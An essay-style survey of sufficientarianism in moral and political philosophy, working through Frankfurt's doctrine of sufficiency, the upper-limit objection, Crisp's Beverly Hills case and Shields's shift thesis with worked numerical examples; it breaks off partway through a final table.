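# Sufficientarianism and the shift thesis: is a future good enough once everyone has enough?

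## Frankfurt's doctrine of sufficiency and the views it opposes

Sufficientarianism is a family of views in moral and political philosophy on which it is especially important that people have enough of some good, such as money, health or welfare. The threshold is the level at which a person counts as having enough. Much of the modern debate goes back to Harry Frankfurt's 1987 article *Equality as a Moral Ideal*, which argued that morality requires each person to have enough money, not that everyone have the same amount. Frankfurt called this the doctrine of sufficiency. Mulligan (2015), in *On Harry Frankfurt's "Equality as a Moral Ideal"*, describes the article as a standard objection to egalitarianism and a seminal contribution to sufficientarian theory.

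Hardly anyone denies that it is bad for people to go without food or medicine. Philosophers disagree about whether, once everyone has enough, it still matters how people divide the rest or how much more there is. The answer bears on taxation, what one generation owes the next, and how to judge possible futures in which nobody is poor.

### Two children and four principles

Thomas Nagel devised a case that separates the main views, and Derek Parfit added numbers to it in *Equality or Priority?*. A parent has two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish.

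| | Healthy child | Disabled child | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 | 16 |

The figures show how well off each child would be, and a gain of one unit is roughly the same benefit for any child. They can't be amounts of money, because a hundred dollars usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one.

Utilitarians choose the suburb because the total benefit is greater there. Egalitarians, in Parfit's sense, hold that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others, which favours the city, where the gap is smaller. Most of them also care about the total, so they have to weigh six points of extra inequality against four points of extra benefit, and Parfit concedes that they have no principled way to do it.

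Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They compare one unit for the disabled child, whose well-being is at 9, with five units for the healthy child, whose well-being is at 20. They choose the city if the one unit counts for more than the five. Here too, Parfit doesn't specify how much more a benefit to the worse-off child counts.

Equality and priority often lead to the same choice, so they are easy to confuse. Parfit distinguishes them with an analogy: people at high altitude find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Prioritarians care about a person's absolute level in the same way. The two views differ when the better-off person loses and nobody gains. Suppose the healthy child in the city falls ill and drops from 20 to 10. A prioritarian sees only a loss, but someone who thinks inequality is bad in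 itself must count this as an improvement in one respect, since the gap has closed. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection.

Sufficientarians must set a threshold before they can choose between the city and the suburb. If the threshold is 10, they pick the city, because both children have enough there while one falls short in the suburb. If it is 9, both children have enough in either place, so sufficiency gives the parent no reason to prefer one. If it is 25, only the suburb brings either child up to the threshold, so a sufficientarian who wants as many people as possible to have enough must choose the suburb, which benefits the child who was already better off. In *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, Casal (2024) writes that, when choosing between a starving stranger and a merely peckish one, sufficiency requires us to help the one who is further from having enough. With the threshold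 at 25, that version of the principle favors the disabled child and therefore the city, so sufficientarians who agree on the threshold can still reach opposite conclusions.

### Why Frankfurt denies that equality matters in itself

Parfit's worry about equality concerns losses that help nobody, while Frankfurt's concerns the person who does the comparing. To judge whether she has enough money, a person needs to know what she cares about and what would satisfy her, and she can't learn either from her neighbour's income. Frankfurt thought that people who treat equality as a goal in its own right keep comparing themselves with others and lose touch with their own needs, an effect he called alienating. In Mulligan's example, Sophie plans her life around having a certain amount of some good, gets exactly that amount, and is content until she learns that Bill has more. Her plan hasn't failed, and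 Bill, who wanted more than she did, may even be the dissatisfied one.

This is sensible advice about envy, but it is less clear that it tells us how to distribute anything. Weithman, reviewing Frankfurt's book *On Inequality*, argues that Frankfurt tacitly assumes we can work out what people are entitled to from what they should care about when they assess their own resources. Weithman thinks this assumption is false. A person may be right to care only whether she has enough for a satisfying life, and still be entitled to an equal share because respect for her as an equal citizen requires it. She need not think about her share if just institutions are protecting it. The objection seems good, because what others owe a person can differ from what she should worry about. It still leaves Frankfurt with a narrower point, which Weithman grants for the sake of this argument. On such a view, equal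 shares matter because equal respect does, so they are not fundamental.

Someone might defend equal incomes by appealing not to the value of equality in itself but to diminishing marginal utility, the economists' generalization that each extra unit of a good benefits a person less than the one before. If this holds for money, and people benefit from money in much the same way, then moving a dollar from a rich person to a poor one raises the total benefit, and equal shares maximize it.

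Frankfurt attacked the generalization that each additional unit of a good benefits a person less than the one before. Some goods give more after a warming-up period than at the start; Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, offers classical music and art-house films as examples. Saving money can have a similar effect. The last dollar a person needs to buy something she badly wants brings her far more utility than any dollar before it, because it carries her across what Frankfurt called a utility threshold. Suppose two people have 120 dollars between them and each longs for an instrument that costs 100. If they split the money equally, neither can buy the instrument, but if one gets 100 dollars and the other gets 20, one of them can.

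So equal shares do not always produce the greatest total. Where they do, equality is only a means to that total, which does not support valuing equality for itself. Parfit agrees on both counts, but he adds that prioritarians don't rely on any generalization about what money does for people, which weakens the argument against them. They claim that "utility has diminishing marginal moral importance", so that even equal benefits count for less when they go to the better off. Because this is a moral claim, no fact about saving up for an instrument can refute it. Frankfurt's 1987 arguments are mostly directed against equality and do much less to explain why anyone should prefer sufficiency to priority. Benbaji similarly complains in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* that Frankfurt's aim was mainly critical and that he never developed his basic idea into a definite ethics of distribution.

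### What "enough" means

"Enough" can mean a limit, past which more would be undesirable, as when a cook says that there is enough salt in the soup. It can also mean that someone has met a standard, which doesn't imply that more would be bad. Frankfurt uses the word in this second sense. He holds that a person has enough money when he is content, or when it is reasonable for him to be content, with having no more than he has. Such a person may still be distressed about his life, but he does not attribute his distress to a lack of money, or could not reasonably do so.

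On Frankfurt's definition, a person with barely enough to get by does not have enough, because people "are not generally content with living on the brink". How much is enough varies with a person's aims and circumstances. Someone can also have enough and still want more. As Chung reads the definition, such a person may mildly prefer a larger income but has no active interest in pursuing one.

Read literally, the "or" in the definition lets a destitute person who has resigned herself to her poverty count as having enough, simply because she is content. Chung takes the standard to be reasonable contentment throughout, which avoids this problem and is surely closer to what Frankfurt wanted.

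Frankfurt's doctrine is also limited to money. Someone with an incurable illness that no treatment can ease may have enough money in his sense, because more would not help, and still have a wretched life. Everyone could therefore have enough money without everyone's life going well. Later sufficientarians mostly set their thresholds in terms of welfare or capabilities (what a person is actually able to do and be), which narrows the gap between having enough and living well.

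In a 1987 article, Frankfurt called inequality among people who all have enough "of no moral consequence". In the 2015 book *On Inequality*, which reissued the article with slight revisions, he softened this to "of no special or deliberate concern". The later wording leaves room for such inequality to matter a little, or to matter through its effects. Frankfurt did not oppose policies that reduce inequality, as Weithman points out, and he denied that his arguments had any political implications.

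### Ten people and forty units

Frankfurt uses an example to argue that equal shares can turn out badly when resources are scarce. Ten people each need at least five units of some resource to survive, and there are only forty units. If the units are divided equally, each person gets four and all ten die. If eight people get five units each, those eight live and the other two get nothing and die. Frankfurt thought it "morally grotesque" to insist on equality here. He wrote that the better response to scarcity is to make sure that as many people as possible have enough, or "to maximize the incidence of sufficiency".

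The figures are right and the verdict is hard to resist, but the example counts against fewer views than it seems to. Utilitarians and prioritarians would also save the eight, because four units do nobody any lasting good and five save a life. Egalitarians can reply with Parfit's point that when a good cannot be divided, fairness may call for a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance. Eight survival rations for ten people look like such a good. The example counts only against the view that people should get equal amounts of the resource whatever the consequences.

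Chung found a more awkward problem. Five units is what a person needs to stay alive, and Frankfurt had insisted that bare survival is not enough. Chung therefore gives each of the ten people a second, higher threshold, the amount at which that person could reasonably be content. These amounts are 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 units. Maximizing the number who have enough means serving the people who need the least, and the first six of them use up the whole stock (6 + 6 + 6 + 7 + 7 + 8 = 40). Six people are content and four starve. If the stock had been divided into survival rations instead, eight people would have lived, but none would have had enough by Frankfurt's standard.

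Frankfurt left himself a partial defense. He called the policy "especially compelling" when having enough coincides with avoiding catastrophic harm, and in Chung's version the two do not coincide. But if Frankfurt relies on this defense, the example supports only the urgency of keeping people alive, not the threshold of reasonable contentment that defines his doctrine. Chung concludes that the doctrine must include some prioritarian commitments.

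### Counting the people who have enough

The rule Frankfurt drew from the example, that we should maximize the number of people who have enough, is now called the headcount claim. Other philosophers, including Dale Dorsey and Edward Page, have defended it, and some economists still treat it as the core of sufficientarianism. *Haves and Have-Nots* (2023), a paper in economic theory, presents the view's basic idea as comparing allocations by how many individuals meet a fixed threshold of well-being.

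Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, is among several critics who think the claim has badly wrong implications for people below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100, one person is at 99 and another is at 1. We can give either one unit to the person at 99 or 98 units to the person at 1. The one unit would bring the better-off person up to the threshold, but the 98 units would bring the worse-off person only to 99. Anyone who counts only how many people reach the threshold must therefore prefer the tiny benefit to the better-off person over the enormous benefit to the worse-off one.

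Dorsey calls such cases "upward transfers", and one can be constructed that involves an actual transfer. Suppose we take 60 units from a person who has 60, and 59 of them are wasted on the way, so that only one reaches the person at 99. The first person is left with nothing, but one more person has enough, so the transfer counts as an improvement under a headcount rule.

Most sufficientarians today reply that they never needed the headcount claim. Knight, in *Enough Is Too Much*, describes the usual aim as providing people with enough, "or as close to enough as is possible". Someone with that aim looks at how far people fall short. In Shields's case, the two people begin with shortfalls of 1 and 99. Giving the better-off person 1 unit leaves a total shortfall of 99, while giving the worse-off person 98 units leaves a total of 2, so this aim strongly favors the larger benefit. *Sufficientarian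 Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026), a formal paper, calls the two approaches sufficiency-count and sufficiency-gap rankings.

Adding up shortfalls does not in itself favour the worse off, because ten units close as much of the total gap whether they go to a person at 80 or a person at 10. Roger Crisp and Robert Huseby, who both defend sufficiency, therefore apply the priority view below the threshold, so that a benefit counts for more the further its recipient is from having enough. This fully answers the upward-transfer objection if crossing the threshold has no extra value.

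Some sufficientarians do want crossing the threshold to have extra value, and they have more to explain. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, points out that "priority to people below the threshold" can mean priority to any benefit they receive, or priority to benefits that lift them over it. He thinks that sufficientarians must accept both and say which comes first when they conflict. Suppose that crossing a threshold of 100 is worth a bonus of 50 units, and leave aside any extra weight for the worse off. Then one unit for a person at 99 counts as 51, which is less than 98 units for a person at 1 but more than 40 units for that person. A milder form of the objection therefore remains as long as crossing the threshold carries a bonus.

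### The positive and the negative thesis

In an influential 2007 article, Paula Casal split Frankfurt's doctrine into two claims that others had tended to accept or reject together. The positive thesis is that there are weighty, and not merely instrumental, reasons to bring people up to the threshold. The negative thesis is that no further distributive principle, such as equality or priority, applies once everyone has enough.

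The words "not merely instrumental" mean that someone can care whether people have enough without accepting the positive thesis. Knight imagines people who need 100 pills to be free of severe pain and for whom any further pills are only decorative. Utilitarians, egalitarians and prioritarians would all care a good deal about the hundredth pill, each for their own reasons. Those who accept the positive thesis think that having enough matters in a way these other reasons do not already explain.

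Axelsen and Nielsen, in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, call the positive thesis "rather uncontroversial", and an egalitarian can accept it alongside a concern for equality. Most of the dispute is over the negative thesis, which does not follow from the positive one, because a person can think it urgent to end deprivation and also think that large inequalities among the comfortable are unfair. Critics make this point in what Knight calls the indifference objection. Shields replaces the negative thesis with the claim that our reasons for benefiting people change once they have enough.

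The negative thesis excludes only further principles about how benefits should be distributed among people. It does not imply that further benefits are worthless. According to Knight, even Frankfurt's doctrine allows another goal, such as maximizing utility, to take over once people have enough. A person can therefore accept both theses and still think it better, other things being equal, for people who have enough to have more.

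How much such gains count depends on the kind of priority that people below the line receive. Timmer distinguishes lexical priority, under which a benefit below the threshold outweighs any benefit above it, however large and however many people would receive it, from weighted priority, under which a benefit below the threshold counts for more but can be outweighed by large enough gains above it. Suppose that either one person at 99 could gain a single unit, or a million people who already have more than 100 could gain 50 units each. Under lexical priority, the single unit takes precedence. Under weighted priority, if a unit below the line counts a thousand times as much as a unit above it, the gains to the million take precedence, because they are worth 50 million and the single unit is worth only 1,000.

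Most sufficientarians have chosen the lexical version. Knight quotes Crisp's demand for "absolute priority" and a similar statement from Huseby, and argues that this is excessive, because even the smallest step towards the threshold would override every other distributive value. He thinks sufficientarians should adopt the weighted version instead. The example of the million is a fair reason to agree with him, at least where the person at 99 loses so little. Sufficientarians who adopt weighted priority must, however, defend a particular weight.

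### From a fair distribution to a good future

These are claims about how to treat people, and a verdict on a whole future requires a further step. Axelsen and Nielsen state the negative thesis "from the point of view of justice". Shields writes about our reasons to benefit people, and Frankfurt about what is important morally. Knight observes that different writers present sufficiency as a theory of justice, of value, of the ethics of distribution or of morality, and he thinks his own arguments carry over from one to another. Perhaps they do, but the conclusions need not carry over as well. Parfit shows why in the case of equality, where a person may hold that it is unjust to distribute things unequally without holding that an unequal outcome is in itself worse. Likewise, everyone in a society might have all that justice entitles them to and still have far less good lives than they could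 have had.

The examples so far have kept the population fixed. Parfit, for instance, asks his readers to compare outcomes that contain the same people, but two possible futures may contain different people, and different numbers of them. The phrase "good enough" also usually describes one life at a time. Segall, in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?* (2014), uses a scale on which a life at 0 is on the border of being worth living and a life above 20 is, according to sufficientarians, good enough. If every life in a future is above 20, we know something important about that future, but we do not yet know how it compares with others.

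Suppose again that the threshold is 100, and that two possible futures have the same inhabitants. Everyone is at 110 in the modest future and at 1,000 in the flourishing one. Someone who calls the modest future good enough might mean any of three things.

She might mean that this future is acceptable. Nobody in it has a complaint of deprivation, and the people who brought it about would have done nothing wrong, even though the flourishing future is better, perhaps much better. This fits Frankfurt's idea of a standard. He remarked that we do not ordinarily criticize a man who deeply loves a worthy woman on the ground that he might have done even better. But that man is choosing for himself, and it is unclear whether people who choose for everyone else may be content so easily.

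She might instead mean that the modest future is as good as any other in which everyone has enough. Then a disaster that took the whole population from 1,000 to 110 would make things no worse, because nobody would fall below 100. None of Frankfurt's arguments supports this. He allows that a person with enough money may still prefer to have more, which would be strange if more were no better.

Or she might mean that improvements above the threshold count, but for less. The flourishing future is then better, and how much better depends almost entirely on the size of the discount. If a unit above the threshold has a tenth of the weight of a unit below it, the 890 extra units per person count as much as lifting each person 89 units out of deprivation, which is nearly the whole distance from nothing to enough.

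Lexical priority fully discounts benefits above the line only while somebody is below it. In both of these futures everyone has enough, so whatever ranks second to relieving deprivation decides which is better. If that is the sum of benefits, even the strictest lexical sufficientarian will think the flourishing future better by the full 890 units per person.

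## The rich and the super-rich: Crisp's Beverly Hills case and the upper-limit objection

Sufficientarians can put every benefit below the threshold ahead of every benefit above it and still add up the benefits above it in the ordinary way. Crisp argued for such a view in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), and his best-known argument for it concerns expensive wine.

### Lafite or Latour

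In Crisp's Beverly Hills case, someone can give fine wine to one of two groups, either Lafite to ten people he calls the Rich or Latour to 10,000 he calls the Super-rich. Each recipient would gain two units of welfare either way.

| | Each of 10 Rich | Each of 10,000 Super-rich | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 80 | 90 | 900,800 |
| Lafite | 82 | 90 | 900,820 |
| Latour | 80 | 92 | 920,800 |

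The figures measure how well people's lives go, not how much money they have. Crisp assumes the wine is a real benefit and invites anyone who finds it trivial to imagine a better one.

The Rich are worse off than the Super-rich, so priority to the worse off seems to favour the Lafite. Crisp finds that somewhat absurd. Even if the groups were the same size, he would see no reason to prefer the Rich. He concludes that once people reach a certain level, benefiting them does not matter more merely because others are better off.

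The lopsided group sizes make the example look stronger than it is. Crisp illustrates the priority view with a scale on which raising someone from 1 to 2 counts for 100, from 2 to 3 counts for 99, and so on down to 1 for the step from 100 to 101. On that scale, the Lafite counts for 41 (21 + 20) for each of the ten Rich, or 410 in total (Crisp's total of 390 seems to be a slip). The Latour counts for 21 (11 + 10) for each of the 10,000 Super-rich, or 210,000 in total. An ordinary prioritarian would therefore give the wine to the Super-rich, as Crisp does.

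Crisp originally used the Beverly Hills case against a revised form of prioritarianism. Suppose we can either raise ten people from 1 to 51, relieving terrible pain, or give 15,000 people at 98 a chocolate worth one unit each. On Crisp's scale the pain relief is worth 37,750 and the chocolates 45,000, so a prioritarian would give out the chocolates. To avoid this, prioritarians might give additional beneficiaries less and less weight the better off they are. But if they discount numbers heavily enough, they will favour ten Rich people over 10,000 Super-rich ones.

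Only the version with equal numbers counts against priority in general, and it is less vivid. Prioritarians can reply that their weights may fall to almost nothing by the time people reach a welfare level of 80, so the reason to favour the Rich is real but tiny. It is hard to tell by intuition whether a reason is tiny or absent.

### What an impartial spectator would feel

Anyone who holds that priority stops at some level should explain why it stops. Crisp looks for an explanation in Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined observer who considers everyone's situation without favouring anyone. Utilitarians have often imagined this spectator as benevolent, caring equally about equal benefits. Crisp makes the spectator compassionate as well, and so more concerned for people who are badly off. The threshold is the level of welfare at which that compassion stops.

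Crisp applies the priority view below the threshold, and gives anyone below it absolute priority over anyone above it, unless the benefit is trivial. He accepts that, with the threshold at 25, this means raising one person from 22 to 24 rather than any number of people from 26 to 100. He thinks this looks less implausible once we remember that compassion doesn't extend to the larger group. It still looks fairly implausible, since the one person remains below the threshold and everyone in the larger group forgoes 74 units.

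Someone with an excellent life can have a dreadful headache, and most compassionate people would want to help. Crisp replies that he uses "compassion" in a theoretical sense, for the special weight we give to the badly off. The spectator would still want to cure the headache, but out of benevolence. People above the threshold therefore lose their priority but still have some claim on the spectator's concern.

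Crisp is tentative about where compassion ends. He thinks it extends beyond meeting people's needs, because a group with all its needs met may still be very poor in a society of flourishing people, and he thinks compassion favours some transfers to them. His own intuition is that "eighty years of high-quality life on this planet is enough" for any being, and plausibly more than enough. But he wonders whether a spectator who knew of trillions of beings with far better lives would set the threshold higher, and he finds the question hard. If learning of distant, happier beings could raise the threshold, it would depend on comparisons, which Crisp wanted to avoid.

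Larry Temkin, an egalitarian, objected that fairness and compassion are different concerns. Crisp replied in *Egalitarianism and Compassion* (2003) that he meant the compassion of an imagined spectator, not our own or the everyday virtue. The spectator's compassion is modified so that it "tracks" just claims, and we imagine it to work out what justice requires. This answers objections that rest on how compassionate people actually feel, but it weakens the explanation. If the spectator's feelings have to match people's just claims, we need some idea of who has a just claim before we know what the spectator feels. The threshold then has to rest on the intuition about Beverly Hills, which compassion can do little to support.

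### The same wine in different worlds

Temkin also railed at giving either group more fine wine while millions of children die each year from preventable causes. Crisp answered that there are no such children in his example, because the two groups make up the whole population of their world. He asks us to imagine being a god who rains down cases of wine on one group or the other.

Cholewa (2024), in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, treats these as different cases and adds another, in which the Rich and the Super-rich live in our world among some eight billion others, most of them worse off. The giver can choose the Lafite, the Latour or nothing. Temkin would choose nothing, but would give the Lafite to the Rich if he had to choose a wine. Cholewa leaves this version unsettled. Because the giver cannot help the poor, withholding the wine benefits nobody, so Temkin's choice invites Parfit's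 levelling-down objection.

Suppose, as Crisp intended, that only these 10,010 people exist. Cholewa's intuition is the opposite of Crisp's. About 0.1 percent of the society are worse off than everyone else through no fault of their own, and Cholewa sees a strong reason to give them the wine, though the much larger number of Super-rich might outweigh this reason.

In the final version of the case, the Rich and the Super-rich live in separate worlds with no contact between them, and the giver lives in a third. Cholewa now agrees with Crisp that the wine should go to the Super-rich.

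Everyone's welfare is the same whether or not the two groups share a world. Prioritarians look only at how well off each person is, so they have no reason to treat the two versions differently. If Cholewa is right to treat them differently, the reason must be how people stand relative to others in their own society, and the case supports a limited form of equality rather than priority. Cholewa accepts this and proposes two thresholds. One is fixed, like Crisp's. The other moves. In a society where the worst off are at 30 and the best off at 50, it might be 40, and once everyone has passed 40 it would rise to 45. People below the moving threshold get some priority, but not absolute priority. A level that rises whenever everyone reaches it is an odd measure of having enough, and it seems simpler to call this a concern for equality.

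Putting the two groups in separate worlds supports Crisp less than Cholewa suggests, because there are still 10,000 Super-rich and only ten Rich. With those numbers, an ordinary prioritarian would also send the Latour to the Super-rich. The case would be a better test with ten people in each world.

Where all 10,010 people live together, Crisp and Cholewa report different intuitions. Crisp tries to discredit the egalitarian intuition with a story about its origin. In his story, early humans resented a neighbour who found more berries, then through natural sympathy felt the same resentment on behalf of their children and later of strangers, and eventually turned the feeling into a principle of fairness. Temkin replied that we sympathize only with complaints we already find reasonable, and Cholewa agrees with him. Crisp allows that relative fairness might be sound whatever its origin. Compassion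 presumably has a natural history too, so the story gives little reason to prefer compassion to fairness.

### Casal's reply

If Crisp is right about the wine, that shows only that some inequalities among people with very good lives are trivial, which is much less than he needs. Casal (2007), in a passage from *Why sufficiency is not enough* quoted by Deveaux (2017) in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality's Harms*, makes the general complaint that those who reject egalitarian and prioritarian reasoning above the threshold have not shown that it never matters how unequally people share what is left over once all have enough. This is the upper-limit objection, also called the indifference objection, which holds that a sufficientarian whose distributive concern stops at the threshold is wrongly indifferent to inequality above it.

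The objection is more persuasive when the good is extra years of life, because many people who don't care who gets the Latour will care who gets those years. Imagine that everyone can expect Crisp's eighty good years, and that half the population has already gained twenty more from an earlier treatment. A new treatment also adds twenty years, but there are only enough doses for half the population. Everyone has enough by Crisp's standard, so if the new doses would do equal good to anyone, his view gives no priority to the people who missed the first treatment.

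Deveaux adds evidence that inequality harms people who are not poor. The Whitehall studies followed British civil servants, all of whom earned well above the poverty line. The first study began in 1967 and covered more than 18,000 of them. Men in the lower ranks had three times the rate of heart disease of men at the top. The difference remained significant after controlling for age, smoking and obesity, and the researchers attributed it to chronic stress and a weaker sense of control at work. This evidence counts against setting the threshold in money and assuming that inequality above it does no harm. It counts less against Crisp's view, because his numbers measure welfare, which heart disease would lower. Frankfurt had also allowed that inequality can matter because of its effects.

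Farrelly (2007) reports in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* that Casal argued that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but cannot replace them, and that some hybrid view is therefore the most tenable. Once everyone has enough, the reasons to end deprivation no longer apply, but other reasons may still apply.

A sufficientarian can accept this. *Why not More Equality?* distinguishes two views about inequality above the threshold. Indifference is the view that such inequality doesn't matter, while agnosticism is only the view that sufficiency doesn't settle whether it does. The upper-limit objection counts against indifference but not agnosticism, though agnostics need another principle to decide who gets the doses.

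Farrelly agrees with most of Casal's argument but also worries that a principle that everyone should reach a minimum gives little guidance when a society can't afford it for everyone. The society then has to choose between groups of disadvantaged people, as it constantly does in health care. He expects that sufficientarians who take such choices seriously will become prioritarians of some kind. Crisp is already close to this, since he applies the priority view below the threshold.

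### Two versions of the negative thesis

Philosophers use the name "negative thesis" for claims of very different strength. The weaker claim is that equality and priority stop mattering once everyone has enough, though more total welfare is still better. The stronger claim is that all distributions in which everyone has enough are equally good.

It is easy to slide from rejecting egalitarian and prioritarian reasoning to the stronger claim, which also rejects maximizing the total. Hickey (2023), in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*, quotes Casal's 2007 wording, which mentions only egalitarian and prioritarian reasoning, and Shields's summary, that "no distributive criteria apply" to further benefits. Whether that summary excludes maximizing the total depends on what counts as a distributive criterion. In her 2024 article, Casal lists utility alongside priority, equality and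 sufficiency among the principles that explain why one distribution is preferable to another. Anyone who reads Shields's summary with that list in mind will arrive at the stronger claim, perhaps without noticing.

Only the stronger claim implies that gains above the threshold are worthless, and Crisp can't accept it without giving up his own example. If all sufficient distributions were equally good, his god would have no reason to rain wine on 10,000 people rather than ten, or on anyone at all. The choice of the Latour depends on 20,000 extra units being better than 20. Crisp therefore needs some reason to prefer the larger benefit, though he doesn't commit himself to utilitarianism above the threshold. He calls it "one plausible view" and notes that compassion doesn't determine what should happen there.

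The weaker claim preserves the value of further gains but does not answer the upper-limit objection. Suppose the threshold is still 25, and everyone in one world is at 60, while in an equally populous world half the people are at 30 and half at 91. The average in the unequal world is 60.5, so someone who cares only about the total above the threshold must prefer it. They must also give no weight to the gap of 61 units, even though the average gain is only half a unit per person.

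### How high to set the threshold

Raising the threshold to answer the objection leads to a dilemma. If the threshold is low, it is objectionable to be indifferent to what happens above it. If it is very high, indifference is easier to accept, but so few people are above it that the negative thesis gives no distinctive guidance about the distributions we actually face.

The verdict in Beverly Hills depends on where Crisp sets the threshold. If it is 50, both groups have enough, and the Super-rich should benefit because that produces the larger total. If it is 85, the Rich fall below it while the Super-rich stay above, so Crisp's principle gives the ten Rich absolute priority however many Super-rich there are, which is the result he found absurd. If it is 95, everyone is below the threshold, and Crisp has to reason as a prioritarian about all of them.

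The sudden reversal at 85 comes from absolute priority, which a sufficientarian need not accept. *Sufficiency or Priority?* describes a weak sufficientarianism on which the extra weight for the worse off declines continuously to zero as people approach the threshold, while the number of people and the size of benefits matter at every level. The Rich, five units below the threshold, would then get only slightly more weight, so benefits to 10,000 Super-rich people could easily outweigh benefits to them. This verdict is more sensible, but the view differs very little from a priority view whose weights level off.

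Axelsen and Nielsen defend the negative thesis by changing what people must have enough of. They say people must be free from serious obstacles in each central area of life. This takes more than meeting basic needs, and a surplus in one area can't make up for a lack in another. In a case of Temkin's, two people with plenty apply for a job and one loses it because of his race or religion. A sufficientarian who measures only overall welfare may have to say that he still has enough. Axelsen and Nielsen say he doesn't, because discrimination undermines his social standing, and no amount of money or health can make up for that. They also say that if aristocrats have two votes and everyone else has one, the people with one vote lack sufficient standing and influence, even though one vote each would be plenty if nobody had two.

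This is a good answer for inequalities that damage status or power, and egalitarians probably have many of these in mind when they object to inequality. It doesn't cover the twenty-year treatment, if those who miss out lose no standing, or Cholewa's second case, in which the Rich may be free of every serious obstacle and still be worse off through bad luck. Axelsen and Nielsen would have to say that such differences are no concern of justice. That position is consistent, but anyone moved by Casal's objection will think it only restates the disagreement.

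Robert Huseby has suggested, as Hickey reports, that there may be one level that it is especially important for people to reach and another, perhaps much higher, above which concerns of justice no longer arise. Sufficientarians would then not have to treat the barely comfortable and the billionaire alike as a matter of justice. But they would need something other than the negative thesis to govern the wide band between the two levels. Shields (2017) goes further and drops the negative thesis altogether, so that distribution still matters above the threshold, but for different reasons.

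### Limits on concern and limits on wealth

The upper limit in the upper-limit objection is a limit on moral concern. Limitarianism, a view Ingrid Robeyns named in 2017, instead limits what people may have. In *The Limits of Limitarianism*, Huseby defines it as the view that there is an upper limit to the amount of money, resources, welfare, capabilities or other goods that people can permissibly have. Crisp would give the Super-rich more wine, while a limitarian about money might want to take away some of their fortunes.

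Hickey argues that sufficientarians have good reason to be limitarians as well. Suppose ten people share thirty units of a resource, and each is entitled to two. Guaranteeing everyone two units leaves ten, so nobody may hold more than twelve. Robeyns's cap, by contrast, applies to resources beyond what a flourishing life requires. She proposed it for the actual world, where many people lack enough, so it does not contradict a negative thesis about what matters once everyone has enough.

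A cap also gives sufficientarians a partial reply to the upper-limit objection. In Hickey's example, a person on 15,000 dollars is just above the sufficiency threshold and a person on a million is above the cap. The gap between them matters, though the gap between 60,000 and 65,000 may not. But a cap doesn't address inequalities among people who are all above the threshold and below the cap, and some of those inequalities may be large.

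A cap on wealth does not imply that further welfare is worthless. A limitarian may hold that nobody should have more than a million dollars and still be glad if people at that limit live longer, make more friends or find a cure for their headaches.

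## A tax that leaves everyone with enough: Shields's shift thesis

A government needs to raise money and can tax either the very rich or some poorer people who are content with what they have. The tax is small, so everyone will still have enough after paying it. Shields uses this choice against the negative thesis. If no distributive principle applies among people who have enough, nobody has distributive grounds for objecting to a tax on the poorer group that spares the rich, yet most of us would object.

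Someone who accepts the negative thesis could answer that the poorer group live closer to the threshold and are in more danger of falling below it later, which is a sufficientarian reason to tax the rich. But even if everyone's position is secure, it still seems wrong to tax the poorer group instead.

### From weaker reasons to a shift

Egalitarians and prioritarians can accept the positive thesis too, so a sufficientarian who gives up the negative thesis needs some other claim to set the view apart.

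The obvious candidate is the diminution thesis, that our reasons to benefit people are weaker once they have enough. It leaves room to care about who pays the tax, but prioritarians already believe it. They can pick any level, such as 100 or 137, and agree that reasons to benefit people above it are weaker than reasons to benefit people below it, so the thesis doesn't give the threshold any special significance.

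Shields therefore proposes the shift thesis. Once someone has reached the threshold, "there is a discontinuity in the rate of change of the marginal weight" attached to our reasons for giving that person more. The marginal weight is how much it matters morally to give a person at a given level one more unit of benefit. This weight falls as the person becomes better off, and Shields claims that the rate at which it falls changes abruptly at the threshold.

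On a prioritarian view, a further benefit matters less the better off the recipient already is. Its weight might fall at a constant rate or at a rate that gradually slows. The shift thesis requires a level of well-being at which this rate changes abruptly. Beyond that level, the weight may fall more slowly, fall faster or stop falling, or it may drop suddenly at the level itself.

Shields often describes the shift more simply as a change in the nature of our reasons. In *Reply to Critics*, Shields (2017) calls this shorthand and says the technical definition matters because it distinguishes his view from the priority view. That definition is wide enough to cover the negative thesis, since going from some distributive reasons to none is one kind of shift. It also covers anyone who gives priority to the worse off at every level but changes the rate abruptly at one of them.

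Huseby (2017), in *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons*, reports a suggestion by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that prioritarianism consists of many small shifts, which would make Shields's view a minimal prioritarianism with only one. That is true if a prioritarian's weights fall in steps, but not if they fall smoothly. Oddly, though, a prioritarian whose curve bends smoothly but very sharply between 99 and 101 has no shift, yet would make almost the same choices as someone whose line bends exactly at 100.

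### The same tax under three sets of weights

Three schedules with invented numbers illustrate how much gains above the threshold could matter if there is a shift. In each, the threshold is 100 and people's welfare runs from 0 to 1,000. A unit of benefit has a weight of 2 for someone at 0, and the weight falls steadily to 1 as people approach 100. The schedules differ above 100. In the bend, the weight keeps falling, but only by 0.001 per unit of welfare. In the drop, it falls at once to 0.05 and stays there. In the cut-off, it is zero.

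| Weight of one more unit | At 0 | Just below 100 | At 110 | At 150 | At 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bend | 2 | about 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Drop | 2 | about 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cut-off | 2 | about 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each schedule satisfies the shift thesis. Suppose the tax lowers the payer's welfare by five units, and the government must choose whether to tax a person at 110 or a person at 1,000. Multiplying each lost unit by its weight gives the moral value lost through the tax. The last two columns give the value of two large gains for comparison.

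| | Tax on person at 110 | Tax on person at 1,000 | Raising someone from 0 to 100 | Raising someone from 110 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bend | 4.96 | 0.51 | 150 | 485 |
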